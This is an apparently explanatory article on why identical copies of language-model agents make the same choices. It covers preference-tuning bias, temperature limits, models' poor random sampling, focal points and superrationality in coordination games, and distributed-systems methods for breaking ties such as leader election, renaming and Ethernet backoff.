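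In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that people tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it, because the extra ones have the same bias.

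A small bias can have a large effect on collisions. A common method of preference tuning gives each answer y a reward r(y) and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities π(y). The probabilities that best balance the two are

π\*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If equally good answers get equal rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities alone. Suppose instead that typical answers get a bonus of α × log π(y). The formula then becomes

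π\*(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature, except that training makes the change permanent. If α equals β, training squares every probability and then rescales them all. Four names with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03, which raises the match probability from 36 to 55 percent. This would happen even if the record of what people prefer were perfectly accurate.

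Researchers disagree about how much of the total loss comes from this stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning removed it. After preference tuning, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in one test got answers that all meant the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions and found that preference tuning removed 23 percent of the base model's diversity in one and 4 percent in the other. The simplest reading is that a model loses variety at whichever stage first trains it on narrow data, and has less to lose afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models were more varied than their target, so the loss isn't inevitable.

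Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. Training rewards a correct method that the model already uses often more frequently than an equally correct but rare one, so the common method tends to displace the rare one. In the Instruct version of OLMo 3, this stage removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics, but its average effect across all 15 tasks was small.

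A developer's choices can greatly affect how alike a model's answers are. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but Parikh found that v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and v3.2 did so in 7.

### Identical prompts and reasoning

Copies usually get their instructions from one template, which removes another possible source of variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer opinion surveys as various imaginary people. When they asked the same imaginary person a question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls brought the overall results 21 percent closer to those of real people.

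The model's most common answer differed between versions of the prompt, but the model was no more random with the varied prompts. An operator could also vary the prompts to separate copies, but only as far as the changes in wording affect the choice. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrased requests could still produce responses that shared whole phrases.

Agents usually reason before they act, but two studies give no reason to expect longer reasoning to make copies' answers more varied, unless the copies are reasoning about how to differ. Parikh compared 25 models with their reasoning switched on and off, and for 22 of them, reasoning made the final answers more conventional. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of the OLMo 3 Think models and found no general gain in the diversity of their answers, though accuracy fell by up to 32 percent on the hardest tasks.

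### Why raising the temperature helps so little

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, but it makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones. A model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose one valid name has the highest score, 100 other valid names score 10 points lower, and 100,000 senseless tokens score 20 points lower. The probabilities are then as follows.

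| Temperature | Favourite name | All other valid names | Senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 73% |

Raising the temperature from 1.5 to 2 takes most of the probability away from the favourite name, but nearly all of it goes to nonsense rather than to the other valid names.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found distributions of this general shape in 14 models, with a few dominant tokens followed by a long tail of mixed valid and invalid tokens. They call the excessive concentration on a few valid tokens a failure of shape, and the mixing a failure of order. The usual way to prevent nonsense is to discard all tokens below some rank or probability, but if valid and invalid tokens mix, any such cutoff either lets in nonsense or discards good options.

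The two failures can occur separately. When one of Meta's Llama models was asked to name a random US state, the valid tokens ranked above the invalid ones. A filter given the number of valid tokens at each step produced fully valid and evenly spread answers. Ordinary filters did worse because they had no information about where to cut.

Losses also multiply as an answer gets longer. For distributions whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on the share of valid answers that adjusting temperature can effectively bring into use. If nearly all the output must be valid, this limit falls by about half with each additional choice the model makes, reaching about 0.1 percent after ten choices.

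For some choices, no available temperature setting is high enough to produce the intended mix of answers. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tests, the two highest scores differed by 14 points. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum for this model was 2. Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that temperature also cannot change which answer ranks first. If the wrong option ranks first, a higher temperature can at best make the options equally likely.

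Many services ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models were as varied as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Can a model choose at random when asked?

Models are poor at choosing at random, which is a natural instruction to give copies that keep colliding. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to make several kinds of random choice, 200 times each. The table shows their results and the match probabilities that follow from them.

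| Request | Favourite | Share of answers | Chance that two copies match | If truly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | at least 61% | 1% |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | at least 94% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | at least 22% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 75% | 50% |

Telling the model not to pick 42 moved 52 percent of its answers to 37. Five other model families each produced certain answers more often than others. Newer models have the same weakness to some extent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city.

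Models can fail to follow a probability distribution even when they understand the instruction. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described six types of distribution to a small Qwen model. For five of them, the model could nearly always state the type and parameters. Yet when they described a coin that should land on heads 0.5 percent of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68 percent. Larger models without special training did no better overall.

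Reasoning through a procedure doesn't solve the problem, because the procedure also needs a random number. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw a number and then use it to select an answer. The number was no more random than an answer chosen directly. The error, measured as the total variation distance from the target, was 0.52 with a plain request and 0.48 with the procedure.

The error also rose at every stage of training in OLMo 2, whose developers published a version of the model from each stage. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In this test, preference tuning raised the error about as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

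### Better prompts, lists and outside randomness

Asking for originality has a modest effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. If every copy gets the same request for originality, the copies will also share whatever ideas it makes more common.

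In another approach, verbalized sampling, the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The second joke has to differ from the first because both are in the same context, whereas five separate copies could all tell the first joke.

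Models are much better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the probabilities, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. That test was easy because the prompt stated the correct distribution. In a harder test, the model estimated how the American public had answered survey questions. Its error was 0.22 when it described the distribution and 0.46 when the researchers combined its separate answers.

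Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about the same as or worse than a simple request for all possible answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 93 percent of the valid answers, compared with 87 percent when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

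A list prevents collisions only if something other than the model draws from it. If the copies each write the same list and then choose from it themselves, they are as likely to collide as they were without it. The list also has to be long. If 30 copies each get a name drawn at random from the same 100, the chance of no repeats is less than 1 percent.

Ordinary software can supply the randomness. The scaffolding might put a different random number into each copy's prompt, along with a rule for turning the number into a choice, or an agent with command-line access could generate a number itself. The model then only has to follow a rule. GPT-4o could do that in Jang and colleagues' simplest test, where it always output a 5 when told to. That test is indirect evidence, because it involved no outside random numbers.

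Six random hexadecimal digits have about 16.8 million possible values. If 30 agents all choose the name "mvp-game-loop" and the software adds six such digits to each, the chance of any clash is about 1 in 39,000. Randomness helps less when agents pick from a short list of tasks, where even perfectly random choices often collide.

Developers can also train models to randomise. Arabi and colleagues had a model answer the same request many times and rewarded each answer according to how rare it was in the group:

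reward = 2 × (target probability − share of the other answers that were the same)

The training rewards answers that the model gives too rarely and penalizes those it gives too often. For the coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the probability of heads fell from 68 to 4 percent after one to three hours of training on a graphics processor. The best method tested without training removed only 19 percent of the overall error. The trained model largely kept its general abilities, but the side effects of such training can be hard to predict. When Jo trained a small Llama model to match the spread of people's answers in a game show, the model became less creative at other tasks.

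## Do focal points help copies or make them collide?

Predicting what the others will do does little to help copies choose different things, so copies that are bad at choosing randomly can't rely on it to avoid collisions. Prediction is more useful when the goal is to choose the same thing. People can often predict one another well enough to do that without communicating, and copies may be even better at it.

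### Choosing the same option without communicating

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A focal point is an option that people who cannot communicate tend to choose because it stands out. In his best-known example, two strangers have to meet in New York City but cannot agree beforehand on a time or place. According to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students gave the same answer, which was to wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both strangers had gone there. Schelling told Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communication.

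Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, compare two explanations of what makes an option stand out. In cognitive hierarchy theories, some people pick whatever appeals to them, others pick what they expect those people to pick, and so on. In team reasoning, players look for a rule that would benefit them all if everyone followed it, such as choosing the only option that differs in kind from the rest.

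Gneezy and Rottenstreich offered pairs of students $5 each for choosing the same option out of three. The students shuffled cards showing the options, so they could not rely on the order. When the options were two little-known presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 percent chose Shanghai, and the students matched no more often than by chance. Yet when asked to find the option that was different from the others, 92 percent picked Shanghai. The students could easily spot the odd one out, but most didn't choose it to match their partner when the other options were famous.

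Focal points also work less well when the players' payoffs differ. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) reports that salient labels often led to coordination when payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when payoffs were even slightly asymmetric.

### Why salience makes dividing harder

The players' choices in the Tianjin example give a 48 percent chance of a match, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen uniformly at random. If they had needed to choose different options, the same choices would have lowered their chance of success from 67 to 52 percent.

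Players can try to correct for this by avoiding the obvious option. Suppose two players have to divide two tasks, A and B, and A is the more obvious choice. A player who ignores the other takes A. A player who expects the other to do that takes B, and one who thinks a step further goes back to A. People differ in how many steps they take, so some end up at A and others at B. Copies with the same context tend to take the same number of steps and collide, and an extra step only changes which task they collide on.

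A focal point can help players divide something if they already differ in a way that both can see. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* discusses Schelling's example of two armies whose commanders cannot communicate but both treat a prominent landmark as the natural place to stop. The landmark divides the territory because the armies approach it from different sides. If they approached from the same side, they would both stop at the same place and the territory would not be divided.

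Aharon and colleagues tested language models in a game with this feature, called the Bargaining Table. Two players have squares at different positions on a board, and each decides which player should get each of several discs. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value. A simple rule is to give each disc to the nearer player, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a player following it. When the model was paired with students' recorded choices, the combined payoff was about 61, compared with 51 when students played one another. If both players had claimed every disc, the combined payoff would have been −42.

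### Superrationality and the Platonia dilemma

A copy could assume that the others will all reach the same conclusion it does, instead of predicting them step by step. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) called this superrationality. If reason alone determines the answer to a problem, everyone who reasons correctly will find it, just as anyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. A superrational player therefore follows the rule that would be best if everyone followed it.

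Hofstadter tested the idea on 20 friends with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Several defectors argued that their choice could not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter agreed, but replied that whatever reasoning persuaded one of them should persuade the others too.

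The 14–6 split shows that his friends did not all reason alike. The argument is stronger for copies because they run the same function, but it still depends on them having similar contexts and on random sampling not leading them to different conclusions.

Reasoning alike helps players cooperate, but it doesn't help them divide up tasks. Hofstadter illustrates this with two concerts on the same evening. A music lover wants to attend concert A and hopes that Jane, who has exactly the same taste, will go to concert B and describe it afterwards. But Jane will want to go to A too. The more closely her taste matches the music lover's, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to go to B. A copy that relies on another copy to take the less attractive task has the same problem.

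In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a rich eccentric offers 20 people a billion-dollar prize, which one of them wins only if that person alone sends a telegram. Superrational players all reach the same conclusion, so nobody wins if that conclusion is "send" or "don't send".

They can, however, all follow the same random rule. Each rolls a 20-sided die and sends a telegram only if one particular number comes up. Under the formula for exactly one copy acting, somebody wins about 38 percent of the time, so each player's chance of winning is just under 2 percent.

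The best shared rule is not always random. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, if both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect

1 + 3p − p²

The expected payoff increases with the probability of cooperating, p, up to p = 1, so the best shared rule is always to cooperate. In the anti-coordination game with two options, superrational players can do no better than each toss a coin, and they still collide half the time.

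The random rule also works only if the players obey it. Players whose roll means they shouldn't send a telegram seem to have nothing to lose by sending one anyway, but if they all think this way, every player sends one. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to follow it. For people who don't trust themselves, he suggests a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result.

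An agent's scaffolding could work like that button, by drawing the number and carrying out the result without asking the model to reconsider. This would also avoid relying on the model to pick a random number, which it does poorly. Suppose ten copies drew numbers from 1 to 10 as GPT-4o did in Jang and colleagues' tests, where 97 percent of the answers were 7. If each copy acted only on a 7, nearly all of them would act. If they used any other number, the chance that exactly one would act would be at most 23 percent, compared with 39 percent with a fair ten-sided die.

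### Chance first, then precedent

Players who play together repeatedly can do better, because a lucky match sets a precedent they can follow later. In 1990 the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analysed repeated coordination games in which the players have no shared names for the options, and so no focal point to start from. Suppose two players choose between two places and learn after each round where the other went. Their best plan is to choose at random until they meet, which takes two rounds on average, and then keep returning to that place, which now stands out because they met there.

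With three places, they need at most two rounds. If they miss each other in the first round, exactly one place remains that neither visited, and both can go there next.

Precedent can also help players divide things. Suppose four copies have to divide four tasks. If each picks one at random, the chance that they all pick different tasks is 9 percent. But if any copy that is alone on its task keeps it, and the others choose again at random from the remaining tasks, they finish in 3.1 rounds on average. This requires the copies to see which tasks others have kept and to choose among the rest with equal probability.

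### Which options stand out to language models

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had previously asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, players could pick any option. In another, they were rewarded only if they chose the same option as a partner. The prompt told the models that this partner was another language model. The table shows the normalised Coordination Index, which averages 1 when players choose uniformly at random. The Llama scores pool three models and the Qwen scores pool two.

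| Questions | Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's choices were spread out until they had a reason to match, but the models' choices were already concentrated, and rewarding them for matching added little. Most of the models' matching therefore came from a tendency to choose the same options, which would also operate when they needed to choose differently.

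Models from one family matched more often than models from different families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outscored the models on the Nottingham questions, but the Llama models on their own scored higher than people. Copies of a single model should match more often still.

The options that stood out to the models were sometimes unusual. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000. Many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number of the five. A reason like this does not help copies choose different options, because they can all find it.

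Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the GPT-oss models and found that more effort did not clearly improve matching and sometimes made it worse. At higher effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. That rule failed because the researchers had shuffled the options between runs.

Copies working from the same prompt would see the options in the same order, so they would all make the same choice if each picked the first. If they were supposed to divide the tasks on a list, they would all take the same one. An operator could spread the copies out by giving each a list that starts with a different task.

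### Does it help copies to know that they are copies?

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models, two hosted by commercial developers and 11 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They told each copy that its counterpart ran on the same model. The two-player tests covered seven types of game, with two to ten options. The researchers rotated the option labels so that a preference for the first label would not look like coordination.

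The hosted models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible joint result in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, including anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Some open-weight models, including three of Google's Gemma models, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

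Sinishaw and colleagues say the scores were low because the copies had the same information and no player index to break the tie. But elsewhere they say they queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, and they do not print the prompt.

The copies must have had different information to score this high. In the two-option game, independent copies with the same context can differ at most half the time, for a score of zero, whereas a score of 0.86 means differing 93 percent of the time. With more options, the maximum score for such copies is also zero, provided every pair of different choices has the same payoff. The only relevant difference that Sinishaw and colleagues describe is the player number, or the corresponding position in the payoff table.

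GPT-5.6 Luna's score therefore probably shows that it can turn a player number into a rule, not that it can choose differently from an identical copy by reasoning alone. If the open-weight models saw the same player numbers, several of them failed to use the information. Repeating the test without player numbers would settle whether Luna depends on them.

Differences between copies can also hurt coordination. In the battle of the sexes game, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, so its copies nearly always chose differently, presumably because each chose the option it preferred.

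Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open-weight models in teams, with four to six agents per game. One game, best shot, resembles the Platonia dilemma because one agent's effort can benefit everyone, but that agent gives up part of its own payoff. With two options, one of the 11 models did as well as the equilibrium and the rest did worse. The researchers left out the hosted models because of cost, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

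### When a convention seems natural

Even when copies only need to agree, knowing that they are copies can make them overconfident. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side of a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The players share 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

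The players cannot agree beforehand whether "light on" means cat or dog, though either convention would work equally well. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5 points, while guessing without a shared convention earns nothing on average. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that either convention was arbitrary but still used "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention and guessed dog.

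Hayler and colleagues told the models that an identical instance was playing the other role, since two copies of one model might be expected to find the same convention natural. After this change, GPT-5.2 removed the wall as Alice in about 5 percent of trials, down from about 75 percent. In the remaining trials it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also removed the wall less often. When the animal was a dog, their rate fell from over 95 percent to around 50 percent.

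A likely explanation is that Alice sees only one animal at a time. Turning the light on seems a natural way to signal whichever animal she sees, but if she does this for both cats and dogs, the signal is useless. A superrational Alice would choose a rule covering both animals before considering which one she had seen.

Another experiment by Hayler and colleagues supports this explanation. They had models write programs that specified what both players should do in every case, then paired programs that the same model had written separately. The table shows the average scores in Cat & Dog.

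| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 |

When GPT-5.2 had to write down a complete rule, its programs nearly always agreed. Claude Opus 4.5's programs worked well alone but mostly used incompatible conventions. There were only three pairs per model, so the averages are rough, but they show that a model can be right or badly wrong when it believes its copies will share its convention. A convention that seems natural in one prompt also may not seem natural in another. The models' choices changed when Hayler and colleagues replaced the light's on and off settings with red and blue or translated the game into German, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

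Agents also need a shared convention for using player numbers and positions, because "Player 1 goes first" and "Player 2 goes first" are equally good rules. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and one has to give way. They lose a point for every turn they take. Each program Claude Opus 4.5 wrote lost 5 points when paired with itself, but pairs of programs it wrote separately lost 68 on average. Programs by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast lost between 5 and 6 points in both cases.

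The effect of more reasoning varied by model. When reasoning effort rose from low to high, the share of trials in which Claude Opus 5 removed the wall rose from 0 to 74 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose only from 6 to 11 percent. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models given more time to reason were more likely to hallucinate a shared convention.

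Hayler and colleagues got better results by explicitly telling agents to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. With this instruction, every pairing of the four models tested, including each model with itself, scored the guaranteed 5 points in Cat & Dog.

But the same warning told symmetric players to reject any role assignment that could be reversed, and players sometimes need one to divide a task. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to go first. With the warning, Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent over 50 games, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 10 percent. Some pairs never crossed, because each agent kept waiting for the other to step onto the bridge.

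## How do distributed systems break ties between identical programs?

When two agents each wait for the other to step onto a bridge, they face a problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. A distributed system is a group of programs, usually on separate machines, that work together by sending messages or using shared records. Engineers often run the same program on every machine, so nothing in the code makes one machine act differently from another. Symmetry breaking is anything that makes programs in identical situations act differently.

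### Why identical programs cannot elect a leader

In leader election, exactly one of a group of processes (running programs) must declare itself the leader, and the others must declare that they are not. A leader can hand out names, tasks or turns, so a group that can elect one can avoid most other collisions too. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical processes sometimes cannot elect a leader.

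Suppose four processes form a ring, and each can send messages to its neighbours. All four run the same code, start in the same state and have no names. They are also deterministic, so a process's state and the messages it receives completely determine what it does next. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes by the computer scientist James Aspnes, proves by induction on rounds that such processes cannot elect a single leader. If all four are in the same state when a round begins, they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages and move to the same next state. They therefore remain alike after every round, and if one ever declares itself leader, the other three do so at the same moment.

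In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh describe a version of the argument in which each process matches only the one opposite it on the ring. That is enough to prevent the election of a single leader, because if one process becomes leader, its match does too.

The result holds however many messages the processes exchange, and even if their program specifies that there are exactly four of them. Two copies of a language model at temperature 0 would be in nearly the same position if they had identical contexts. Each could offer to take the first task and leave the second to the other, and each would receive the same offer.

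The proof depends on several assumptions, and removing any one of them opens up a different remedy.

| Assumption | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No process has a name of its own | Identity | The process with the highest number wins |
| The same state always leads to the same action | Chance | Each process flips a coin |
| All processes are in equivalent positions | Order | Everyone requests numbered resources from lowest to highest |
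| Processes act in step, and nothing outside them treats them differently | An arbiter | A shared record accepts one claim and rejects the rest |

Real programs rarely run exactly in step, so small differences in timing often break ties by chance. But there is no guarantee that timing differences will break a tie, because the programs could still stay in step for an entire run.

### Giving each process a number

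If every process has a unique number, they can break ties by letting the highest number win. Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published a simple election algorithm based on this rule in 1979, building on work by Gérard Le Lann. The processes are arranged in a ring, and each sends its number clockwise. A process passes on any number higher than its own and any it has already received, and discards any lower one. A process that gets its own number back must have the highest, so it becomes the leader.

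Suppose the numbers of four processes, read clockwise, are 3, 1, 4 and 2.

| Round | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 reaches process 1, 1 reaches process 4, 4 reaches process 2, 2 reaches process 3 | Only the 3 and the 4 go further |
| 2 | 3 reaches process 4, 4 reaches process 3 | Only the 4 goes further |
| 3 | 4 reaches process 1 | The 4 goes further |
| 4 | 4 reaches process 4 | Process 4 is the leader |

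This election takes eight messages. In the worst arrangement, where the numbers decrease clockwise, four processes need 10 messages and 1,000 processes need about 500,000. If the 1,000 numbers are in random order, the average is about 7,500 messages.

The method fails if two processes both have the highest number. Each receives the other's number, mistakes it for its own and declares itself leader. An operator could cause this by duplicating an agent along with its settings. A process crash can also stop the election, because messages no longer get round the ring.

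The code that ordinary processes share includes the rule that the highest number wins. Language model agents may need that rule in their prompts, because copies don't always settle on the same convention. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests language model agents on leader election, and a group scores a point only if exactly one agent says it is the leader.

### Getting a short name

Unique identifiers, such as network addresses, are often very long numbers. They can distinguish an agent from all others, but they don't determine which of ten tasks each of ten agents should take. In the renaming problem, processes that already have unique long names must each obtain a different short one. *Tight Bounds for Asynchronous Renaming* (Alistarh, Aspnes and colleagues, 2014) describes renaming as a constructive form of disagreement, the counterpart of consensus, in which all processes must settle on one value.

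If all the processes are present from the start, each can take its rank as its new name, so that the lowest long name becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. But if some can start late, run slowly or crash, the others can't distinguish a crashed process from one that is about to join. A process named 52 that detects no others will take the name 1, and so will a process named 17 that arrives later.

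The problem becomes solvable when there are more names than processes. *Renaming in an Asynchronous Environment* (Attiya, Bar-Noy and colleagues, 1990) gives a method that needs n + t short names for n processes, of which up to t may fail, as long as t is less than half of n. With this method, ten processes of which up to four may fail would need 14 names. The paper also proves that deterministic methods need at least n + 1 names. Methods that use random choices can give each process a different name with exactly n names, but there is no fixed limit on how long they take.

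Alistarh and colleagues propose a method that works like a tournament. Processes enter a network of parallel wires, and wherever two of them meet, they use an operation called test-and-set, which exactly one of them can win. The winner leaves on the upper wire and the loser on the lower one. Each process takes the number of the wire it comes out on. With four wires, no process needs more than three contests, and if only two processes enter, they come out on wires 1 and 2, whichever wires they entered on.

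The number of contests per process grows only with the logarithm of the number of processes. With a deterministic method, by contrast, an unlucky process may have to take about one step for every other process. Alistarh and colleagues prove that even an enormous supply of names doesn't help, because the process still has to find out which names the others have taken.

### Flipping coins

Two identical processes can break a tie without unique names if each can flip a coin. In each round, both flip a fair coin. If one gets heads and the other gets tails, the one with heads becomes the leader. Otherwise, they flip again. The coins differ half the time, so the election takes two rounds on average. The chance of a tie lasting through ten rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

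No fixed number of rounds can guarantee that identical processes will elect a leader, even if they flip coins. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that if some number of rounds were always enough, programmers could write a fixed set of coin flips into the code. The processes would then be deterministic and still elect a leader, which Angluin proved impossible.

Itai and Rodeh extended the idea to a ring of any known size. In each phase, every remaining process becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number of processes remaining. Each candidate sends a token around the ring, and all the processes count the tokens.

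- If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader.
- If there are several, only they continue to the next phase.
- If there are none, everyone tries again.

The expected number of phases is 2 for two processes and 2.17 for three, and it approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. Without the rule that reduces the number of candidates, it would approach 2.72, which follows from the formula for the probability that exactly one copy acts.

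The processes can do even better by using the tokens' arrival times as well as their number. If the candidates are spaced unevenly round the ring, the tokens reach each one in a different pattern, and a fixed rule can pick one pattern as the winner. This version needs about 1.58 phases on average in a large ring. It must still restart if the pattern is symmetric, as when two candidates are on opposite sides of a ring of four.

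Itai and Rodeh also gave a method for processes that do not act in step. Each active process flips a coin and sends the result to the next active one. A process drops out if it flipped 0 and the active process before it flipped 1. About a quarter of the active processes drop out in each round, but they can't all drop out, because a process that flips 1 always stays in. After enough rounds (about 20 for a ring of 16), each remaining process sends a counter round the ring to check that it is the only one left. If it isn't, the election starts again.

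All these methods require the processes to know roughly how many of them there are. *Dining Philosophers, Leader Election and Ring Size problems, in the quantum setting* (2017) outlines the reason. If an election succeeds in a ring of n processes, both halves of a ring of 2n could happen to get the same coin flips as the smaller ring. Each half would then behave just as the smaller ring did and elect its own leader. Knowing the ring's size to within a factor of two is enough to prevent this. Processes with no estimate can't be sure that an election has produced only one leader.

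### Waiting for a random time

The best-known practical use of chance to break ties is in Ethernet, which connects computers over a shared cable. In *Ethernet*, Metcalfe and Boggs (1976) described a version at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center with about 100 machines on a kilometre of cable. If two machines send at the same time, their signals interfere and neither message gets through.

On a shared Ethernet cable, each machine listens before it sends and waits if the cable is busy. This prevents most collisions but causes others. When a message ends, all the waiting machines find the cable free at the same moment and "pile on together", as Metcalfe and Boggs put it. Agents waiting for the same lock could likewise all try to take it as soon as it becomes free.

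In exponential backoff, each machine waits for a random time after a collision before it tries again, and the average wait doubles with each further collision. In a common version, a machine that has had c collisions waits between 0 and 2^c − 1 time slots, with each number of slots equally likely.

Suppose machines A and B collide. Each chooses a wait of 0 or 1 slots, both choose 1, and they collide again. Each now chooses a wait of 0, 1, 2 or 3 slots. A chooses 3 and B chooses 1, so B sends first, and A hears B's message and waits until it ends. The chance of a repeat was 1/2 after the first collision and 1/4 after the second, and would have been 1/8 after a third. After a first collision, two machines therefore have a 1 in 64 chance of colliding three more times. If both had waited fixed times of 1, 2 and 4 slots, they would have collided every time.

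When Q machines are waiting to send, the best rule is for each to send with probability 1/Q in each slot, as it is when exactly one copy should act. But no machine knows Q. Doubling the wait after each collision makes up for this, because repeated collisions suggest that Q is large.

Metcalfe and Boggs calculated how much of the time a busy cable would carry useful messages if the machines followed the best rule.

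| Machines waiting to send | Messages of 4,096 bits | Messages of 512 bits | Messages of 48 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% | 39% |
| 64 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

Message length matters much more than the number of machines. A machine needs about as long to detect a collision as to send 48 bits, so settling who goes next takes little time compared with sending a long message, but a lot compared with sending a short one. Ethernet machines also stop sending as soon as they detect interference, whereas in Aloha, an earlier radio network in Hawaii, colliding messages ran to the end. Agents that compete for a task before starting work resemble Ethernet machines, while agents that discover a collision only after finishing the work, as Carlini's did with the Linux kernel, resemble Aloha's.

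Backoff can be unfair. The winner of a contest goes back to short waits for its next message, while the loser still has a long wait, so one busy machine can win many times in a row.

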